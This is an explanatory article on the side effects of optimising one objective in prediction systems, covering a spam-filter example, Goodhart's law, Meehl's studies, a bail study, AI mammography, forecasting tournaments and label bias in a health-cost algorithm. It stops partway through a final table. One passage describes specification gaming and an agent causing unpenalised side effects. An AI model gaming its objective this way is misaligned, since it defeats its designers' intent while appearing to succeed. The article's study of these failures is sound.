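# Side effects of optimising a single objective in prediction and classification systems

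## What a prediction system is told to optimise

A prediction system is a computer program that uses recorded information about a case to estimate something not yet known about it, such as whether a borrower will repay or how long a patient will stay in hospital. When the answer is one of a fixed set of categories, the program is called a classifier. Its builders collect past cases with known answers and have a computer search for a rule that leads from the information to the answer, instead of writing the rule by hand. They choose a single number that measures how wrong a rule's answers are, and the computer looks for the rule that makes this number as small as possible. The method works well, and banks, hospitals and email providers use it every day. But the search ignores everything the number leaves out, including things people may care about a great deal. Researchers call the damage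 this causes a side effect.

### One spam filter, from data to decision

For example, an email provider might want to build a filter that keeps junk out of its customers' inboxes. Each message in its archive has two *features*, the recorded inputs that the filter will use. These are the number of links and whether the sender is a stranger to the recipient. Each message also has a *label*, the recorded outcome that the filter should predict, which is whether the recipient pressed the "report spam" button.

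The *model* is the rule that turns features into a forecast. A common kind, logistic regression, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results to a constant, and squeezes the total z into a probability between 0 and 1:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Suppose the weights are 0.9 for each link and 1.5 for an unknown sender, and the constant is −2. A message with three links from an unknown sender then scores −2 + 2.7 + 1.5 = 2.2, which corresponds to about a 90% chance of spam.

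The provider needs an *objective*, or loss function, to grade that forecast. This is the single number that training makes as small (or, in some settings, as large) as possible. For probabilities the usual choice is the log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. If the message is spam, the 90% forecast has a loss of −ln 0.9 = 0.105. If it is not spam, the model gave that outcome a probability of only 10%, so the loss is −ln 0.1 = 2.303, about 22 times as much. A wrong forecast of 99% would have a loss of 4.605.

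Training means finding the weights w that give the lowest average cost over the n past messages in the *training set*:

$$\min_{w} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_w(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here x is a message's features, y its label, f the model and ℓ the loss. Textbooks such as *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) call this problem empirical risk minimisation. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) describes the process as gradually tweaking the numbers that make up the model. In logistic regression, the computer takes the forecast minus the label (1 for spam, 0 for not spam), multiplies it by the value of a feature, and subtracts a small fraction of the result from that feature's weight. If the three-link message was legitimate and the fraction is a tenth, the weight on links falls by 0.1 × 0.9 × 3 = 0.27, to 0.63. The weight on unknown senders falls to 1.41 and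 the constant to −2.09. The message's forecast is now 77%, and its loss drops from 2.303 to about 1.47. The computer does this over and over across the archive until the average loss stops falling.

A filter with a low average loss on the archive may still do badly on new messages, because a model with enough adjustable weights can memorise the archive. *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (2017) distinguishes learning from memorising by the error on cases outside the training data. Builders therefore hold back some messages as a *test set*. If the loss is low on the training set and much higher on the test set, the model is *overfitting*, which means it has picked up chance patterns in the archive along with the real one.

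Two other measures are common. *Calibration* is how closely forecasts match observed rates. If a model is well calibrated, about 30% of the messages it gives a 30% chance of being spam are spam. *AUC* is the chance that the model ranks a random spam message above a random legitimate one, which is 0.5 for random guessing. It depends only on the order of the forecasts, so a model can have an excellent AUC even if all its probabilities are far too high.

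The provider sets a *decision threshold* to determine what the filter does with each message. Google's teaching page *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* gives the example of two emails with spam probabilities of 0.99 and 0.51. A threshold of 0.5 sends both to the spam folder, while a threshold of 0.95 sends only the first. The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If losing a legitimate message is 19 times as bad as letting a spam message through, filing a message as spam makes sense only when its spam probability exceeds 19/(19 + 1), or 0.95. People have to choose that ratio, because the log loss doesn't supply it.

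### Four substitutions

The customers want an inbox that holds every message they would care to read and nothing else. This *goal* is not a quantity that a computer can minimise, so the builders replace it with a *proxy*, a quantity they can measure. Rudner and Toner treat this as close to unavoidable, since the usual design of learning algorithms requires people to specify a simplified version of what they want. The builders make four such replacements between the goal and a working spam filter, and each one can introduce a side effect.

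The side effects begin when a label replaces the goal. A spam filter trained on users' reports learns to predict which messages people will report, and these are not always spam. Some users press "report spam" on a newsletter they signed up for because that is quicker than unsubscribing. Hardly anyone searches the spam folder for legitimate messages, so many of the filter's worst mistakes go unrecorded. Rudner and Toner describe a real case of the same kind, a tool Amazon built to rate job applicants' résumés from one to five stars. It was trained on the résumés of people the company had hired in the past, so a high rating meant "similar to earlier hires" when the company wanted it to mean "strong candidate". After several months, Amazon's engineers found that the tool marked down résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain".

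The error measure then converts the forecast and the label into a number to minimise. Log loss assigns 2.303 to any legitimate message with a 90% spam forecast, whether it is a shop's sale announcement or a job offer, although no recipient would consider those mistakes equal. The provider could give some messages more weight in the average, but somebody would first have to decide which messages and how much. Computational convenience also influences the choice of loss. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* points out that this choice helps to determine whether a computer can find the minimum efficiently.

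Next, the provider wants a filter that works on future mail but can only measure its loss on a finite sample of past mail. The textbook *Machine Learning* (2018) calls the average loss on the sample "a proxy for the average prediction error". The standard justification for using this proxy, as *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) explains, assumes that the training cases are independent draws from one fixed, unknown distribution, but spammers change what they send. The average also doesn't protect small groups within the sample. If the archive holds two million messages in English and three hundred in Welsh, a filter can do very badly on Welsh while its average loss barely changes. A test set taken from the same archive has the same gaps, so a good test score is weak evidence that the filter avoids either problem.

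The last replacement uses a threshold to turn a predicted probability into a decision. EPFL's course page *Evaluating a classifier* calls the threshold "a choice". The provider also chooses what happens to a message above the threshold, such as showing a warning banner, moving the message to a folder or deleting it. A mistaken 96% forecast does little harm if it only triggers a banner, but it may lose somebody an invoice if the message is deleted. The forecast's log loss is the same in both cases.

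Rudner and Toner use a different division, with three levels of specification. The ideal specification is what the designer wants, the design specification is the proxy that goes into the system, and the revealed specification is what the system does in use. The label, error measure and sample all belong to the design specification, but they seem worth keeping apart because they need different fixes. More data helps with the Welsh messages, but another million button presses would not reduce the newsletter problem.

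### Side effects and Goodhart's law

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) brought the phrase "negative side effects" into use in AI with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which lists five research problems about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. In their example, a robot is rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also damage the electrical sockets or the walls, and listing every possible disruption may not be feasible. Amodei and colleagues argue that an objective which covers one aspect of a large environment "may implicitly express indifference over other aspects", so a system optimising it will cause major damage whenever doing so brings even a tiny advantage on the task. They also expect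 side effects to be bad on average, because the state of the world before the robot moved may already reflect what people prefer.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) is mainly about agents, programs that act on their surroundings and collect rewards. It says that systems that only output a recommendation, such as speech systems, typically have "relatively limited potential to cause harm". *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Google Research's 2016 announcement of the paper, describes all five of the paper's problems as minor issues for now. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, a 2020 survey by Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, also focuses on autonomous agents, and attributes side effects to models that leave out parts of the environment.

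The 2016 judgement looks too optimistic for prediction systems. Amazon's résumé tool only output recommendations. Rudner and Toner say it is unclear how much recruiters used it, but an applicant whom a recruiter passes over because of a star rating still loses the interview. The harm a recommendation can do depends on who acts on it and how automatically. It is therefore useful to define a side effect broadly, as a change for the worse in something people value that the objective does not count. This definition covers both the broken vase and the lost job offer. It excludes changes that nobody minds, which is consistent with Amodei and colleagues' remark that there is no need to avoid a side effect everyone likes.

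Specification gaming is a different failure, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define as behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. A system that games its specification scores well without doing the job, unlike the robot that breaks the vase but still delivers the box. Krakovna and colleagues attribute the failure to a misspecified task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm, and add that a better algorithm may find a loophole that a poorer one would miss.

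The general suspicion of proxies is older than machine learning and comes from social policy and central banking. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), the American psychologist Donald Campbell warned that the more weight a quantitative social indicator carries in decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the processes it should monitor. Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, had monetary targets in mind when he said at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". According to *Goodhart's law* (2018), an unsigned web posting that reads as his own account, central banks had targeted whichever measure of the money supply had tracked incomes most steadily, and the relationship then broke down worst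 for the chosen measures.

Goodhart's law is best known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", quoted in FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers. Hoskin's *The 'awful idea of accountability'* (1996), a study of accounting and management, had already widened Goodhart's original remark to every measure that becomes a target. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) concludes that Campbell and Goodhart noticed the problem independently, Campbell first, though the law is named after Goodhart. Goodhart called his original remark "a throwaway line in a speech" in an interview for the book *Tickbox*, quoted by the book's author in Radix UK's *Big data*. The law is an observation about what tends to happen and was not derived from a theory.

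Campbell and Goodhart were both thinking of people who respond to a target, but Goodhart's law can also apply to a classifier trained on data that does not respond, such as a spam filter's archive of past emails. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines the effect as optimisation causing the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse, whether or not anyone reacts to the target. Two of the four mechanisms it distinguishes need only selection on an imperfect proxy.

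### Where the optimising happens

A classifier can have harmful side effects without having any aim or plan. The finished spam filter only multiplies, adds and squeezes the result into a range between 0 and 1. The optimising happened earlier, in the search over weights, which is also just arithmetic. Each weight is adjusted by the forecast minus the label, multiplied by the feature and a small fraction.

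Suppose that 1,000 messages in the archive come from one cheap web host. Of these, 900 are spam and 100 are invoices and enquiries from small firms, and no other feature distinguishes the two groups. Without knowing the host, the model gives every message a 50% chance of being spam. Each forecast then has a loss of 0.693, for a total of 693. If the builders add the host as a feature, training raises its weight until all 1,000 messages get 90%. The total loss falls by more than half, to 900 × 0.105 + 100 × 2.303, or about 325. With a threshold of 80%, the filter removes all 1,000 messages from the inbox, including the 100 legitimate ones.

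Most customers are better off with the new filter. Its forecasts are also perfectly calibrated on these messages, since 90% of those given a 90% chance of being spam are spam. The objective includes the small firms' mail as a hundred errors with a loss of 2.303 each, but the gain on the other 900 messages outweighs them. It has no term for the errors all falling on the same few senders every week, and the provider may learn of this only when one of them complains about an unpaid invoice.

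## Why statistical models can beat experts at narrow tasks

Builders accept errors like the lost invoices because statistical models often predict better than the people who would otherwise do the job, even trained professionals, if the task is narrow enough. The earliest evidence predates the electronic computer and concerns prisoners in Illinois.

### A century of comparisons

In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess worked with the Illinois Parole Board to predict which prisoners would reoffend after release. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes Burgess's method, which needed only pencil and paper. He listed 21 factors, including a man's age, the type of offence and whether he had held a job before, then scored each factor 0 or 1 and added up the points. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points in their favour committed another crime, compared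 with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

In a 1928 report, Burgess compared his score with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists, using records of 1,000 men who had appeared before the board. The psychiatrists classed each man as likely to violate parole, unlikely to, or uncertain. Burgess predicted success for anyone with at least ten points. The table shows the share of each kind of prediction that was right.

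| | "Unlikely to violate" | "Likely to violate" |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's score | 86% | 51% |

The score matched or beat both psychiatrists in both columns, although it never beat the better of the two by more than a point. It also gave a prediction for every man, whereas the psychiatrists could call a hard case uncertain, and those men don't count against them in these figures.

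The psychologist Paul Meehl generalised this kind of contest in his book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). In clinical prediction, a specialist weighs the information informally and reaches a judgement. In statistical (or actuarial) prediction, a fixed rule based on how often things happened in the past produces the answer. Meehl insisted that both sides receive the same information, so that the contest would test only how they combined it. That information could include a clinician's impression of a patient's facial expression, if somebody recorded it in a form the rule could use.

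Meehl discussed a dozen studies besides Burgess's and kept collecting more for the rest of his career. The statistical rules were seldom worse than the clinicians and often much better. In 1986 he wrote that no other controversy in social science had produced so many different studies that agreed so uniformly.

Recht gives the results of two later reviews. Grove and colleagues (2000) looked at 136 predictions. Mechanical rules, which include any step-by-step procedure, beat clinicians by at least about five percentage points in 46% of them. The two were within about five points of each other in 48%, and clinicians were substantially better in less than 6%. Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) considered only statistical rules. The rule did better in 52% of their 48 predictions, the two were about even in 38%, and the clinician did better in 10%.

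A statistical formula often only matches an expert's accuracy. That is still a fairly strong argument for using the formula where an expert's time is expensive, and Grove and colleagues found that when mechanical rules did beat experts, the margin was often large.

### Why averages favour a formula

Recht's explanation is that Meehl's rules all but settle the result before anyone makes a prediction. Suppose a clinic wants to predict relapse among N patients. Patient i has recorded features x and an outcome y, which is 1 for a relapse and 0 otherwise. A forecaster makes a prediction p for each patient, and a scoring function S, agreed in advance, sets a penalty for each combination of prediction and outcome. The forecaster's result is the average penalty, so lower is better:

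$$S_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i} S(p_i, y_i)$$

The forecaster has only the features to go on, so two patients with the same features must get the same prediction, p(x). The terms of the sum can therefore go into groups, one for each combination of features. Let n be the number of patients in a group and q the share of them who relapse. That share of the group incurs the penalty S(p, 1), and the rest incur S(p, 0):

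$$S_{\text{avg}} = \sum_{x} \frac{n_x}{N} \Big\{ q_x\, S(p(x), 1) + (1 - q_x)\, S(p(x), 0) \Big\}$$

Changing the prediction for one group does not affect the others, so the forecaster can minimise each bracket separately. A bracket contains only the prediction, the scoring function and the group's relapse rate, so once the clinic has chosen the scoring function, the best prediction for a group depends only on that rate. A patient's life story matters only if it changes the recorded features and so moves the patient into another group.

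The Brier score, a common choice for S, is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome. If 30% of the patients in a group relapse, a forecaster who gives all of them the probability p can expect an average score of

$$0.3\,(1-p)^2 + 0.7\,p^2 = 0.21 + (p - 0.3)^2$$

The forecaster can't reduce the 0.21, because no one can tell from the features which patients will relapse. The second term is zero only when p is 0.3, so a formula that always gives 0.3 scores 0.21.

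An experienced clinician might give half of these patients a probability of 0.1 and the other half 0.5, depending on her mood or on whom she saw last. Both forecasts miss the true rate by 0.2, which adds 0.04 to her score, for a total of 0.25. Her forecasts average 0.3, so she is neither too pessimistic nor too optimistic on average, but her inconsistency makes her score worse than the formula. The log loss used for the spam filter would give the same ranking, since it too is lowest at the group's true rate.

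Experts can be inconsistent. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan describes an American justice system in which different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and the same judge treats cases differently from day to day.

Recht uses the term "metrical determinism" to mean that the choice of measure determines the best action. This is also why the small firms lost invoices, since achieving the lowest average loss requires making the same forecast for all mail from their web host.

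In practice, nobody knows a group's true rate in advance, so a model has to estimate it from past cases. The estimate may be poor if the features are uninformative, if there are so many that consistent patterns are hard to find, or if records have missing entries. The derivation shows that the best possible prediction is a statistical one, but people still have to check whether a particular model comes close to it.

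If much of the advantage comes from consistency, even a crude formula should do well. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes discussed rules that add up weighted features, as logistic regression does, but with weights not fitted to the outcomes. Some rules weighted every feature equally. Others used random weights, with a person choosing only whether each feature counted for or against. Both kinds predicted better on average than the expert judges in the studies he reviewed.

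Burgess's score was a rule of this type, with 21 equal weights. Equal weights work particularly well when data are scarce, because fitted weights may then reflect chance patterns in the sample. *Psychological AI*, an article on algorithms informed by human psychology, describes a similar modern method for predicting whether defendants will appear in court. The method selects features by machine learning, fits a regression and then rounds the weights, making them less precise in order to improve prediction.

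### Judges, bail and the missing outcomes

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge has to decide whether the defendant will await trial at home or in jail. The decision depends on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared judges with a machine-learning model on about 758,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. The model used the current charge, the defendant's record and the defendant's age, which was the only demographic feature. It was trained to predict whether a released defendant would fail to appear in court, the only risk that New York law asked judges to consider. The study's headline figures for "crime" refer to these failures to appear.

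The model's ranking suggested that the judges were making large mistakes. They released almost half of the 1% of defendants whom the model rated riskiest, and more than half of those they released failed to appear in court.

However, a fair comparison is difficult because the judges' own decisions produced the data. A court can find out whether a defendant returns only if a judge releases him. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Spam filters have a version of it, since people rarely check the spam folder for legitimate mail. Suppose two defendants have identical files, but one makes threats in the courtroom and the judge jails him. Only the calm defendant's outcome enters the data. A model trained on that data would learn that people with such files are safe to release, and no record would contradict this.

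Kleinberg and colleagues got around part of the problem by using the way cases are assigned. Which judge hears a case in New York depends largely on who is on duty, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 out of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The researchers can have the model choose ten of the lenient judge's 90 to jail, then compare crime among the remaining 80 with crime among the strict judge's 80. Every outcome they need is known, because the lenient judge released all 90. The model did better than the strict judges in these comparisons, with less crime for the same number of people in jail.

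This method can't show what would happen if the model released people whom even the lenient judges had jailed. To simulate a complete policy, Kleinberg and colleagues estimated those outcomes from released defendants with similar records. In one simulation, the model reduced crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. No court tried the policy, and the estimates would be too optimistic if judges had good reasons for jailing people that do not appear in the files.

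The study also suggests that inconsistency is part of the problem. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second model to predict what the judges would decide, with no information about which defendants later missed court. Ranking defendants by its predictions gave better results than the judges' actual decisions. The model had no information about risk that the judges lacked, but it applied their usual standards consistently.

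A judge may also have aims that the model leaves out. Kleinberg and colleagues call the resulting error omitted payoff bias. For example, a judge might release a defendant with a fairly high risk of missing court because the likely harm is small, and jail one with a lower risk because he might hurt somebody. If the comparison counts only missed court dates, the judge appears to be bad at predicting them when she is pursuing another aim. The same kind of omission produces side effects, but here it distorts the evaluation by making the model seem better than it is.

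Kleinberg and colleagues tested two of these other aims, violent crime and racial fairness. Every category of crime fell in the simulations, including violent crime, so the gains did not come from releasing more dangerous people. They also tested versions of the model that limited the racial composition of the jail population, for instance by keeping the shares of Black and Hispanic defendants the same as under the judges. These versions still reduced crime by more than 22%, which was nearly all of the original gain.

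These tests are reassuring, but they can only cover aims for which records exist. If a judge wants to keep a parent at home with small children and nobody records who has children, omitted payoff bias remains possible. Recht makes the related point that the people such systems replace often consider benefits that "actuarial evaluations" leave out. He also quotes an objection by Wang and colleagues (2024) that treating pretrial risk as a prediction problem does not help discover better interventions. A model can rank defendants by their chance of missing court, but the ranking doesn't show whether a reminder or a bus ticket would have got them there.

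### Mammograms and tournaments in 2025 and 2026

Studies of old court records depend on estimates of what would have happened. Medical researchers can run randomised trials instead, and the final results of MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, are now available. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial's AI group, a commercial program gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, mammograms scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scoring 10 went to two. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

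*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports a trial of nearly 106,000 women. The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening, either before the next round or within two years of the last one. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial was designed to show that AI support was at most 20% worse, and the result met that standard because the confidence interval's upper limit, 1.18, is just below 1.20.

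The headline of Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced fewer missed cancers, but chance could easily explain the difference between 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group (p = 0.41). The evidence for better detection is stronger. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group, and it correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both. Lund University also reports that radiologists had 44% less reading to do.

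MASAI tests whether a model can pick out the images that need a second reader. A radiologist read every image, so unlike Meehl's contests, it doesn't compare a program with a doctor. Picking out these images is a narrow task with a digital input, and follow-up shows within about two years whether a woman had cancer, so one would expect a model to do well.

Forecasting world events seems much less narrow. The question might be whether a company will file for a stock market listing by March or how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. The AI systems that now enter forecasting tournaments use large language models, which are trained on enormous amounts of text, and they read the news before giving a probability. These systems have improved very quickly. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that, as of October 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a Brier score of 0.101 on ForecastBench, a standing test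 of AI forecasters. Superforecasters, the people with the best records, scored 0.081, which is better by 0.02, or half of what the wavering clinician lost.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, with one from the company Cassi AI at the top. The institute, which runs ForecastBench, last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and extrapolates from them, so the comparison becomes less reliable with time. It planned to collect new predictions in autumn 2026.

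The forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) projected in February that AI systems could overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027. A tournament already under way at the time suggests that this projection was cautious. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that in spring 2026 a team of the ten best AI systems trailed a team of ten professionals by 1.25 points per question, a difference that chance could explain. In the second quarter of 2025, the AI team had trailed by 20.03 points.

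Metaculus points out that the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the AI team's wins were by larger margins, so the contest was nearly a draw by average score even though the professionals clearly won more questions. Individual results were less close, with nine of the ten professionals beating every AI system.

On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. One tournament is weak evidence that AI systems are generally better forecasters than people. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches.

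The same essay's explanation for the improvement fits Meehl's results quite well. Human forecasters use subjective judgement largely because fuller analysis would take too long. An AI system can base almost every part of a forecast on historical rates, and in half an hour it can do research that would take the essay's author a week. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from the website of Ethiopia's election board. Such extra research breaks Meehl's rule that both sides get the same information. Some of the AI systems' success must come from collecting more data, so tournaments are a poor test of whether humans or AI systems combine data better.

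Tournament questions also differ from many of the questions decision-makers ask. A judge wants to know what a defendant will do if released, and a government wants to know what will happen to crime if it changes police funding. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional questions about a year earlier and found that AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Researchers in the field expected gradual improvement but thought the best human forecasters were still ahead.

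### Where the advantage runs out

Meehl's result applies to questions with a short list of possible answers, and he considered clinical expertise indispensable for open-ended ones. A formula can estimate how likely a depressed patient is to relapse, but a clinician has to work out what is troubling the patient and what to try next.

The data must also be machine-readable. This condition excludes much less than it did in 1954, when computers could barely recognise printed characters. Hospitals now keep detailed electronic records, and language models can read the notes in them. But Recht warns that turning every decision into a simple statistical one narrows the range of things people can do. An institution that wants to use a formula may drop the questions and observations that don't fit into it.

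A formula also works only if the future resembles the past. Recht notes that technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems because old ones lose accuracy as people's behaviour changes. Medical risk scores are updated less carefully, and some stay the same for decades even though they become ineffective within years. Sudden changes are a problem for experts too, because earlier cases offer little guidance when new ones are completely different.

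The formula is more accurate on average, but that may not help someone whose case is unusual. In Meehl's famous example, a Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. A clinician who knows this will put the probability of his going near zero, while a table of past Fridays still gives 90%.

Meehl accepted that clinicians may be good at noticing "broken legs", unusual facts that make a statistical prediction wrong for a particular person. But he said we should record each time a clinician says "this one is different", count how often she is right, and ignore her if she still does worse than the actuarial table.

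The relapse example shows how accurate the clinician's exceptions need to be. Suppose the clinician who gives half her patients 0.1 and the other half 0.5 is responding to something real that the features leave out. If 10% of the first half and 50% of the second half relapse, her Brier score is 0.17, which beats the formula's 0.21. If the rates are 20% and 40%, she ties with the formula. If the difference is any smaller, her insight is real, but her forecasts exaggerate it so much that the formula scores better. The studies that Meehl and his successors collected suggest that experts usually either exaggerate this much or have no extra insight. The best remedy, where possible, is to record what the clinician has noticed and add it to the features.

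A model can beat experts and still predict poorly, because some outcomes are hard for anyone to predict. COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts have consulted for more than a million defendants, uses over 130 variables, but according to *Psychological AI* it predicts no more accurately than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task.

The Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, is a well-known demonstration that statistical models can predict life outcomes poorly even with detailed data. They gave 160 research teams data on more than 4,000 American families, with nearly 13,000 variables covering each child's life from birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, such as school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The best models explained about 20% of the variation in grades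 and material hardship and about 5% in the other four outcomes. They were barely better than a simple regression with four variables chosen by an expert.

Ian Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find the reasons for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024). They separate two sources of error. Learning error arises because a model has too few cases from which to estimate the pattern, and more families or a better algorithm could reduce it. Irreducible error remains even if the model has the exact rate for every combination of features, like the 0.21 in the relapse example. Some of it comes from things the survey never measured, which better questions could capture. The rest comes from events after the last interview. For example, a parent's job loss when the child is twelve may change the child's grades at 15, but it can't appear in records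 from age nine.

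## When the measured outcome is not the outcome wanted

The teams in the Fragile Families Challenge predicted poorly, but they were trying to predict the outcomes they cared about, such as eviction, which an interviewer can record. Many prediction systems are trained on labels that only stand in for the outcome people want to know about, such as arrests used to measure crime or clicks used to measure enjoyment. If the labels differ systematically from that outcome, the system has *label bias*. Its builders may not notice, because they test the model against the same kind of label they trained it on.

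### Medical bills and illness

American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments with their usual doctor. Places are expensive, so many hospitals use commercial software to find the patients who would benefit most. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people in the United States each year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of the largest products. They had its inputs, its objective and the patients' later health records, which outside researchers can rarely obtain together.

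The algorithm was trained to predict the total cost of a patient's care in the following year. Its features came from a year of insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. At the hospital in the study, patients with scores in the top 3% qualified for the programme automatically. If a patient scored above the 55th percentile, the hospital asked the patient's doctor to consider enrolment.

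The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015. The scores predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost an average of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, where enrolment became automatic, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same scores.

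This happened because the health system spent $1,801 less per year on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, but people with little money may still struggle to get to a clinic or take time off work. Obermeyer and colleagues also point to distrust of the health system and to doctors' perceptions of Black patients. They cite a randomised trial in which Black patients accepted more preventive care if their doctor was Black.

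A simplified example shows how an accurate cost model produces the gap. Suppose each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of spending for a white patient and $1,500 for a Black patient. A correct forecast of $6,000 then corresponds to three conditions in a white patient and four in a Black patient. The model doesn't need to know anyone's race, because past spending is one of its features and is already lower for the Black patient. If R is the score, C the later cost and H the number of chronic conditions, the scores can satisfy the first line below while the second is also true:

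$$E[C \mid R, \text{Black}] = E[C \mid R, \text{white}]$$

$$E[H \mid R, \text{Black}] > E[H \mid R, \text{white}]$$

E is the average among patients with the same score. The first line means that the scores are calibrated for cost in both groups. A better cost model would satisfy the first line more exactly but would not change the second.

Average spending would not have exposed the problem. The health system spent more on Black patients in the study than on white patients, $8,442 a year compared with $7,540, because the Black patients were sicker. But it spent less on them than on white patients with the same illnesses.

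The researchers estimated the effect on enrolment with a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the automatic cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the share of Black patients in the automatic group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A working algorithm would probably produce a smaller change, because the simulation uses each patient's actual number of conditions that year, which nobody knows when the software calculates the scores. The simulation also swaps patients in only one direction, so a very sick white patient below the cut-off stays there. The figure is better evidence of a badly wrong ranking than of what a corrected programme would look like.

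The researchers' experiments with other labels give a more realistic estimate. They trained three models on the same records, excluding race, and changed only the label. For each model, the table describes the highest-scoring 3% of patients whose records were not used in training.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
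| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total costs to chronic conditions almost doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group, without any rule about race. The selected patients were also sicker, but they accounted for less of the hospital's future spending.

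Whether that drawback matters depends on the programme's purpose. Hospitals partly want to save money, and it is reasonable to think the most expensive patients offer the largest savings. The Society of Actuaries judged the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer said that cost was an efficient summary of a patient's needs, available in many data sets and usable without cleaning.

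But these programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies, and they increase some other spending, such as on primary care. Total cost therefore seems a poor label even for a hospital that only wants to save money. Avoidable costs would fit that goal better, and using them as the label makes the share of Black patients 1.5 times as large as it is with total costs.

### When an extra feature makes predictions worse

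When a label is biased, giving a model an extra feature may improve its predictions of the label but worsen its predictions of the outcome people care about, as Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) show in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*. Builders usually add features when they suspect that a model is missing something, and the standard advice is that this can't do much harm if they have plenty of data, because training will give a useless feature a weight close to zero. The paper shows that this advice can fail.

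Builders of the risk scores that judges consult often use later arrests as a proxy for crime. A model of new crimes has to rely on the crimes that police find out about. The New York bail study largely avoided this problem because it predicted missed court dates, and courts know whether a released defendant turned up.

Suppose two men each had two arrests last year. The first lives where police make an arrest for 40% of offences, and the second where they make one for 10%, so the first man committed about five offences and the second about twenty. People in both areas commit ten offences a year on average, and each man's total next year will be halfway between his total last year and that average.

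| | Heavily policed area | Lightly policed area |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests last year | 2 | 2 |
| Offences last year | 5 | 20 |
| Offences next year | 7.5 | 15 |
| Arrests next year | 3 | 1.5 |

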